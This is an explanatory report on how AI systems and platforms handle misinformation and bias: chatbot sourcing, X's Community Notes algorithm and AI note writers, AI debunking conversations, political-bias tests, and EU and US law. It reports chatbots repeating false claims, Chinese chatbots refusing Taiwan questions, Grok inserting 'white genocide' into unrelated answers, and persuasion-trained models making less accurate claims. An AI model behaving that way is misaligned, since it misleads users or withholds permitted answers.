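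A chatbot that searches the web needs a rule for handling sources, such as not confirming a news story unless at least one credible page addresses it directly. Training the model to admit uncertainty isn't enough, because ten pages that agree on a false claim can make it confident.

NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that over that year the chatbots added web search and stopped declining to answer. Because these changes happened together, the figures can't separate their effects, but NewsGuard attributes errors about breaking news to the chatbots' greater willingness to answer.

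A chatbot that declines to answer a voting question can still help by linking to the state's election website. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that AI platforms directed voters there less than half the time. Chatbots can also decline for bad reasons. The Chinese chatbots refused questions about Taiwan because the subject was politically sensitive, even where good evidence existed, and a user can't easily tell such a refusal from one caused by a lack of sources.

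### Who rates the sources?

Most of these measures rely on someone's list of credible sites. Vykopal and colleagues used ratings of about 8,000 domains from Media Bias/Fact Check, and they acknowledge that such ratings may reflect regional or cultural biases. They also cite an analysis of 65,000 AI responses in which left-leaning and centrist sources often had higher reliability ratings. The ratings alone can't show whether the raters favour those outlets or the listed outlets really do differ in accuracy. A fairer test would have people with different politics check individual articles without knowing who published them.

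A rating also describes an outlet's general record, not the accuracy of a particular story. In June 2025 a false report that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran appeared in the *Telegraph*, which NewsGuard scored at 75 out of 100, and on News.com.au, which it scored at 100. A chatbot that relied on those scores would have repeated the report with confidence. The airline denied the report on its own website, which a news rating doesn't cover.

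A developer who treats unrated sites as reliable lets in new propaganda sites such as AmigoNews, part of a network that French investigators traced to Chinese state media employees and that Copilot cited about the petition. Excluding all unrated sites would prevent this, but it would also shut out small local outlets, which may be the only ones to have covered a story. Credible sources supported 82% of GPT-5's claims about health but 64% of its claims about local matters, so a strict rule would hurt users most on subjects where good information is already hard to find.

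## Can deployed systems correct false claims that people already see or believe?

Giving a chatbot good sources doesn't correct false claims that people have already read elsewhere. Community Notes, on X and on Meta's platforms, attaches users' corrections to misleading posts. Once a note appears, it roughly halves reposting of the post, but most proposed notes never appear. Researchers have also tested chatbots that argue with people about their false beliefs. These conversations have lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, though so far mostly among study participants.

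### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Twitter originally recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, so a side with many active raters could push its own notes through. On 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the company replaced voting with a bridging algorithm. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's first name, describe how it predicts each rating:

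predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. μ is the average over all ratings, i_u is how generous this rater usually is, and i_n is how helpful this note is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from who tends to agree with whom. If both are on the same side, their product is positive. The algorithm then predicts a good rating even without a high i_n, so a helpful rating raises i_n only a little.

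In an invented example, μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for every rater, and raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1.

| | One-sided note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the +1 side | 90, all helpful | 50, of which 40 helpful |
| Ratings from the −1 side | 10, none helpful | 50, of which 40 helpful |
| Share of helpful ratings | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's own term (i_n) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
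| Passes the old 84% rule | Yes | No |
| Passes the bridging rule | No | Yes |

The one-sided note received a 1 from its own side (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) and a 0 from the other side (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5), so most of its support counts as viewpoint.

The main threshold is the same as in 2022: a note's own term must be at least 0.40 (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). Its viewpoint must now also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several smaller checks. The threshold for labelling a note unhelpful was −0.08 in 2022, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives it as −0.05. X recalculates the scores every hour and normally fixes a note's status after two weeks.

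The algorithm also penalises large values of i_n, which holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that add no support:

note's score = average support × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and support is what remains of each rating after subtracting the average, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint. The bridging note above has an average support of 0.5. It would score 0.26 after 10 ratings and would need 36 to reach 0.40. With all 100 ratings, it scores 0.46.

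### What a note does to readers and reposts

In a 2022 survey experiment on Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a misleading post with a note the algorithm had rated highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw the post alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. However, when the researchers asked whether the post was "accurate", the notes had no significant effect. They suspect that some readers accept that a claim is wrong but still feel the post expresses a larger truth. In a separate test on the live platform, users who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. The researchers worked for Twitter, but outside studies have found effects at least as large.

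*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) followed 237,677 posts reposted more than 431 million times. Community notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. A later study by Slaughter and colleagues found a 46% drop in reposts.

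Notes have side effects too. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review, cites evidence that they lead users to post angrier replies and can draw attention and followers to the accounts they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable reduction in later misleading posts by authors whose posts received a public note, compared with authors whose posts had only a hidden one.

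### Few notes, and late ones

X publishes about 9% of proposed Community Notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Commenters have usually challenged the post long before then. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts and found that the first comment correcting the post with reasons or evidence appeared after a median of six minutes. The median time for a note to be written, before it could be published, was 9.7 hours.

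The delay matters because posts spread early. Laprevotte cites findings that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has occurred. If a note then cuts the remaining 20% by 62%, total engagement falls by only about 12%. X never shows a note on 91% of posts with a proposed note. If the posts that do get a visible note had typical reach, engagement across all posts with a proposed note would fall by about 1%. The true figure is probably higher because widely seen posts attract more raters. Some of the notes that X doesn't show are also wrong or unnecessary.

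Elections are a hard case because the parties rarely agree. Before the 2026 American midterms, NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election posts it checked on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Some of the false claims came from posts by X's owner, Elon Musk. Requiring agreement across viewpoints protects readers from partisan notes but also lets one side keep an accurate note hidden.

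Many other notes fail because people stop rating them. Laprevotte identified 529,847 notes that failed only on the main score. A third of them would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X has already published. The measures include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a replay of past ratings, this rule published 75% of the notes that X had published, typically about an hour earlier, and 35,945 that X had not. Raters judged these extra notes about as helpful as the notes that only X had published. A replay can't show how people would try to manipulate the rule once they knew about it.

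### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own team run AI systems that propose Community Notes. People still do all the rating, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes reaching helpful status each day has since risen by 86%. They work for X's parent company and built its AI system, Community Writer, which produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026.

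Their system predicts which posts are likely to earn a published note, drafts several notes with versions of Grok, and discards drafts that other models predict raters will dislike. It checks each submitted note's ratings every minute and may delete the note after as few as three ratings, which saves raters' time. Its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up over half of the published notes.

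In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, outside researchers Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Reached helpful status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Reached unhelpful status | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

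Human notes were published more often, but that comparison is biased against the AI notes. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored significantly higher. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes, though the preference was weakest among right-leaning raters. The advantage was clear on health and conspiracy theories but small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, where a web search is less likely to show whether a claim is true.

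In Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that suggestions improved the notes, especially suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. Yet these notes reached helpful status less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. They mostly covered posts that had no other notes, so even a low success rate may be a gain.

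None of these comparisons measures truth directly. X's AI note writer learns from what raters found helpful, so, like a chatbot trained on human approval, it may learn to avoid only the errors that raters notice. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes, and the subject has plenty of authoritative sources. Someone should repeat that check on a random sample of AI-written notes about less settled subjects.

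### Fact-checkers and removal

Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending professional fact-checking in the United States and introducing Community Notes. By September, it had published 6% of the more than 15,000 notes proposed, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. The 2026 midterms were the first national vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that notes did appear on politicians' posts, but that the amateurs writing them behaved differently from professional fact-checkers.

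Professional fact-checks work when people see them. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites a meta-analysis finding that they reduced both belief in false claims and willingness to share them. But most claims are never fact-checked, and the checks are slow. During the 2022 midterms, the median fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared.

Notes are faster, but Miller and colleagues cite research showing that they often build on professional fact-checks, particularly when they address already documented misinformation. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore also weaken its notes. European fact-checkers suggested a compromise to Meta's Oversight Board, in which certified fact-checkers' notes would get a faster route to publication.

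Unlike a note, deletion stops a post from spreading on the platform altogether. But a mistaken deletion silences someone who was right, whereas a mistaken note leaves their words up for readers to judge. Deletion therefore makes most sense where a delay of 26 hours could get somebody hurt. Meta follows roughly this division in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, and still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

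### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A chatbot can respond to one person's reasons for believing a claim, whereas a note has to correct everyone with the same few sentences. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that facts alone could not change such beliefs.

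To find out why it worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two new experiments with 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it. A model summarised the belief in one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

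| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
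| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, which achieved little. The conversations worked somewhat better on people who trusted AI, but they also worked on people who had little trust in it. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may matter a little.

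The effect is large for such a short conversation, but in the second experiment only 23% of those who initially believed the theory ended up thinking it more likely false than true, compared with 1.5% of those who discussed something else. These experiments measured belief straight after the conversation, so they can't show whether the effect lasts. They also can't show how many committed believers would start an argument with a chatbot outside a study, where they have little reason to.

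### When persuasion costs accuracy

Even if facts persuade people, training a model to use them as persuasively as possible risks making its claims less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to the prompt up to 27%. The models became more persuasive largely by including more information, and the methods that had this effect also made their claims less accurate.

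The two sets of results are consistent because people respond to specific, relevant claims and often can't tell during a conversation which ones are false. In the standard debunking conversation, the AI made about 26 factual claims. If 95% of them were true, one or two would be false. If training for persuasion lowered accuracy to 80%, about five would be false, and the person might be more convinced.

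Debunking may be less exposed to this problem than political argument, because the evidence is mostly on one side and the model doesn't need to invent any. In the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. The newer experiments suggest that a developer gains little by instructing the AI to persuade, since it worked about as well when instructed only to inform. It also worked with half as many words and a third fewer claims, which leaves less to check.

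A company that builds a debunking system should reward it for accuracy rather than for changing minds. It should check each claim against a source before sending it, and measure belief change only afterwards. It should also test the system on conspiracies that really happened. If a conversation lowers people's belief in Watergate as much as their belief in a faked moon landing, the system is making them generally doubtful rather than better informed.

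### Protecting the raters' verdict

Community Notes needs protection from organised voting. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that had posted the story asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group making up 5–20% of raters could suppress notes it targeted.

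X makes such campaigns harder by requiring new contributors to predict the outcome of several notes correctly before they can write their own (*Community Notes*, 2025). It also publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can detect manipulation after the fact. This openness matters more now that one company supplies so much of the system. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

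### Is there anything comparable for discrimination?

Community Notes works because readers can see the false claim. A job applicant who sees only their own rejection letter, or a woman who is never shown a job ad, has nothing to attach a note to. The closest equivalent for discrimination is Meta's system for correcting the delivery of housing ads, which uses group statistics instead of volunteers' judgment.

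Openly prejudiced posts are easier to answer. Hangartner and colleagues reported in 2021 that replies appealing to empathy led some Twitter users to delete xenophobic posts and write slightly fewer of them, while humour and warnings had no consistent effect. Empathy did little against conspiracy theories, so a system built to correct false claims may not do much against prejudice. No platform appears to use such replies on a scale close to that of Community Notes.

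Notes can also harm minorities. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that a misleading note could win agreement among majority groups and be published over a minority's objections. This can happen on X because its algorithm still places everyone on a single scale of viewpoints, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) confirms. Suppose 100 people rate a false note about an ethnic minority. The 90 raters from the majority rate it helpful, and the 10 from the minority rate it unhelpful. If both groups are evenly split between left and right, the algorithm finds no difference in ratings by viewpoint. With the same starting value of 0.3 as before, the note's average support is 0.6 and its score is 0.55, well above the threshold.

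A second viewpoint scale might capture that disagreement, but only if enough members of the minority rate notes for the algorithm to learn it. The Oversight Board therefore recommends extreme caution in countries where the divisions that drive violence don't fit on a single scale, and advises Meta to start in places similar to those where it already has data.

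## Whose idea of fairness and truth is built in, and what does the law require?

X's engineers decided in advance which disagreements Community Notes would take into account when they placed everyone on a single scale of viewpoints. Every design measure involves similar decisions, such as which error rates to equalize, what share of pictured executives should be women, or which news sites count as credible. The main objection to design measures is that developers settle these disputed questions out of others' sight.

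### Choices made out of sight

Users can notice and contest the removal of a post more easily than a change in a system's design. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a post for breaking a rule, and to let the user appeal. But if a platform cuts the weight its ranking formula gives to replies from 10 to 1, thousands of posts lose readers and the people who wrote them receive no notice, because nobody has judged that those posts broke a rule. Chatbot users likewise get a fluent answer with no sign that different training would have produced a different one.

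xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Colorado by the company that makes Grok, warns that whoever aligns the dominant models can "quietly alter what counts as 'truth'". Grok had already supplied an example. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its standing instructions. People noticed because the result was so crude. A subtler change could have lasted much longer.

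Filters are only partly better in this respect. Someone has to write the filter's policy and set its threshold, and the users who judged reclaimed slurs disagreed about what should be allowed. A user can appeal against one blocked post but can't see that the filter flags their dialect twice as often as other dialects.

Defenders of design measures reply that an unadjusted system also reflects choices. The health software that predicted costs instead of illness put Black patients at a disadvantage, even though its makers hadn't adjusted it for race. An employer that accepts everyone who scores 0.8 has in effect chosen calibration over equalized odds. This is a good answer to the view that leaving a system alone is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular adjustment.

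Developers can also publish their objectives, as xAI did when it put Grok's standing instructions online after the May incident. Those instructions are easy to read, but X's published ranking formula omits the weights X actually uses, and even a complete formula wouldn't show how each group fares. Outside audits can show this. Paired tests of Meta's ads did so without access to Meta's code.

A third reply is to let users choose. That suits a social media feed, where the ranking affects the person who picks it. It suits hiring less well, because the employer picks the software and the result affects the applicant.

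### Distortion or correction?

Some critics regard debiasing as political distortion. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 AI law, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in results between races or sexes. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the government reasoned that a company can avoid such differences only by considering race and sex, so the law "compels discrimination". The law also exempted differential treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which xAI called a preference for the kinds of discrimination the state liked.

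The other side argues that a neutral procedure reproduces any inequality in its inputs, as the admissions models did, and that calling its output the undistorted truth lends authority to old prejudice. They can add that Colorado's law covered only *unlawful* differences. Tech Policy Press notes that the law did not expressly require anyone to embed ideological bias.

Both sides have good examples, many of which can be checked. Gemini's adjustment was a distortion because it produced false pictures of Black German soldiers from 1943. Changing the health software's target corrected the software, making it both fairer and more accurate.

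The hard cases are those where groups really do differ in the outcome being predicted. In the hiring example, 50% of group A and 32% of group B would do the job well. People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whom to hire. Some will say that a tool should report this difference accurately. Others will say that the difference probably reflects unequal schooling, and that a tool which rejects more of group B for that reason helps to prolong it.

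### Measuring political even-handedness

Developers have started to measure whether their models favor one political side. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that works like a paired audit, with political positions in place of names. It contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For example, one request is to argue for the Democrats' health policy and the other is to argue for the Republicans'. A language model grades whether the two requests in each pair received equally thorough and willing help.

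| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic wrote the test and graded it with one of its own models, though GPT-5 largely agreed with the grades. The top four models scored too close together for the differences to mean much, and newer models have since replaced them.

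In October 2025, OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions it had written on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It looked for five faults: stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. They did worst on emotionally charged questions, especially strongly liberal ones.

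OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political answers were biased.

Another method is to ask the public. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On average, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and instructing the models to be neutral made them seem less slanted. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's results, because a model can argue equally well for either side and still lean one way when asked a direct question.

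None of these methods measures truth. If one party makes a false claim about vaccines, a model that writes equally persuasive essays for both sides will pass a paired test while misleading half its readers. Whoever writes the test must decide which questions have two reasonable sides, so the test itself involves the value choice that critics object to. Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality is impossible for similar reasons, but that developers can still approximate it. Publishing the test questions, as Anthropic did, at least lets people dispute the choice.

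### Europe: assess the risk, examine the data

The Digital Services Act sets requirements for both process and design. Platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria by which they recommend content. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year whether their systems, including recommenders, create risks, for example to fundamental rights or elections. They must take reasonable steps to reduce any risks they find. The law doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. A platform therefore has a reason to document its work carefully, but it may also avoid looking for problems it would have to fix. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

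The same large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict what a user wants. This is a design requirement, and a company can weaken it by making the option hard to keep. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one, and ordered Meta to make the choice last. Even a lasting choice may do little to reduce hostility, since switching to a chronological feed did not reduce affective polarization in the experiment on X.

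The European Commission has been slow to apply the Digital Services Act to ranking. The first fine under the Act, imposed on X in December 2025, concerned the blue checkmark, the register of advertisements and researchers' access to data rather than ranking. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X's recommender to cover the move to a system based on Grok. The next month it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. The TikTok case comes closest to requiring a different design, because deleting individual videos would not resolve the complaint.

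The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit and education, to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against those biases. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs will become new training data. These requirements govern the provider's process and set no numerical limit on the gap between groups.

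The Act lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. Without that permission, a company could comply with privacy law by not processing such data, and so not find out whom its software disadvantages.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software. Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime, but a rejected applicant can't yet rely on the Act to ensure that anyone has examined the data.

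### Washington: neutrality and disclosure

American federal policy mainly addresses the opposite danger, that developers will adjust too much. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It cites image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so it adopts one side's view of what counts as neutral.

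The order regulates only the federal government's purchases of models. It describes a required result, but vendors can meet much of it by disclosing, for instance, their standing instructions, specifications or test results. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors now have good reason to test their models for even-handedness and publish favorable scores, but less reason to look for unequal treatment by race, since a buyer might see a correction as ideological.

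A second order, from December 2025, led the Federal Trade Commission to propose a policy in July 2026 that would treat some steering of AI outputs as consumer deception. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the policy targets companies that steer outputs towards undisclosed aims instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that such steering can be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a state law.

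A company could avoid the problem by telling users what its system prioritises, though Reed Smith note that it would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. This disclosure rule partly answers the objection about hidden choices. But companies could easily get around it by adding a standard disclaimer to everything, or by no longer correcting biases so that they have nothing to disclose.

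The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, objects that the proposal would have the government decide which outputs are accurate enough. It also argues that the Commission can't override state laws that Congress has left in place. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, replies that obeying a consumer-protection law is not deceptive.

Another weakness of the proposal is that it treats the unadjusted output as the accurate one. A score learned from the decisions of prejudiced admissions officers is inaccurate until someone corrects it. Under the Commission's approach, a company might have to disclose the correction but not the prejudice. The public comment period closed on 31 July.

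### The states: four ways to regulate a hiring tool

Colorado's law has changed quickly. Its 2024 statute would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, that drops this duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The replacement keeps requirements for notices and explanations, and the rights to correct wrong data and ask for human review (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

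Other places regulate differently. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) summarises the rules in Illinois, Connecticut and New York City. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone don't prove a violation.

| Law | In force | What it demands | Likely incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
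| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | A result: no discriminatory effect from AI in employment decisions | Measure gaps and close them |
| Connecticut SB 5 | October 2026 | A result: using AI is no defence against a discrimination claim | Test before use, since evidence of testing may help |
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 | A process: a yearly independent audit and notice to candidates | Get an audit done, whatever it finds |
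| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due January 2027 | A process: notice, explanation, correction, human review | Explain and review single decisions well |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | No discriminatory intent | Avoid evidence of motive, with little reason to measure results |

The employer that accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B would face different consequences in New York and Illinois. In New York, its auditor would divide the lower rate by the higher and publish a ratio of 0.4. The audit law would let the employer carry on, although the published figure might well prompt a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. In Illinois, the gap itself could make the employer liable.

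In Colorado, each rejected applicant could ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the software. But the reviewer would find a correctly calculated score of 0.2, and the law doesn't require companies to correct scores. Individual review misses the same problems as an output filter, although it will help someone whose file has a wrong date or omits a qualification. Colorado has replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with a right to appeal, which resembles a move from design to filtering.

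Process rules also depend on someone checking compliance. Mills reports that the New York State comptroller audited New York City's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective, with misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Penalties of up to $1,500 per day of unlawful use will deter few employers if the city rarely checks for violations.

Colorado's enforcement is uncertain for other reasons. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation first. The draft rules of October 2026 kept the January start date. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that businesses have only an informal assurance that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". An April order of the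 U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also pauses enforcement, including enforcement of replacement laws, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The new rights may therefore take effect some time before anyone enforces them.

### Workday and the maker's responsibility

The court in *Mobley v. Workday* may decide whether a company that makes hiring software is responsible for the software's results. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He says employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and the plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits".

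On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims against Workday continue, without deciding whether they were true. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that California's discrimination law can apply even to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state. Workday can also be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. The judge also kept a claim that the software can use career gaps as a sign of illness.

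Direct liability puts the incentive in a useful place, because only the maker can change the training data or the model.

An earlier ruling in the same case allows companies to keep some bias testing private. In May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Workday did not lose this protection by stating publicly that it tests for bias. A company can therefore advertise its testing and keep the results secret. The three lawyers advise companies to run such tests under legal direction, which is sensible for a client but makes audits less likely to reveal hidden choices.

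The case is still far from a verdict. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November. In one, Workday asks the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims, arguing that for most of them there is no evidence its AI scored them. Workday also says that applicants described the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument would be stronger if it compared rejection rates, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing.

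Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Federal agencies are unlikely to fill the gap. In April 2025 the president ordered them to stop using the results standard in civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The order didn't repeal the statutes, so private plaintiffs can still bring claims under that standard. In July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday make an early appeal of a ruling that allowed such claims for age discrimination (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the decision).

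### Suing over the design instead of the post

The main legal obstacle to lawsuits over misleading or hateful posts is Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what their users publish. Plaintiffs have tried to get around it by suing over product features such as ranking or autoplay rather than the posts.

Courts disagree about whether ranking counts as the platform's own conduct. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok had recommended a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine Black worshippers in Charleston. It held that arranging other people's posts is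 part of publishing them.

If the law protects ranking as it protects hosting, a platform faces no liability for choosing an objective that spreads racist posts. Treating ranking as the platform's own conduct would make that choice a legal risk and give the platform a reason to change the objective. The platform might also filter more heavily, since deleting anything doubtful is quicker than rebuilding a recommender.

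Design claims have done better where the harm doesn't depend on the content of any post. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their addictive features had damaged her mental health. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed after the death of a teenage user.

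Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care. It does not prescribe a particular design or a numerical result, whereas Meta's housing-ad settlement set targets for who saw the ads. Plaintiffs often try to show that a safer design was available. The feed experiments could provide that evidence, since one of the new rankings slightly reduced partisan hostility without reducing the time people spent on X. But a company that runs its own experiments also creates a record of what it knew, so the risk of a lawsuit could discourage research into which designs are safer.
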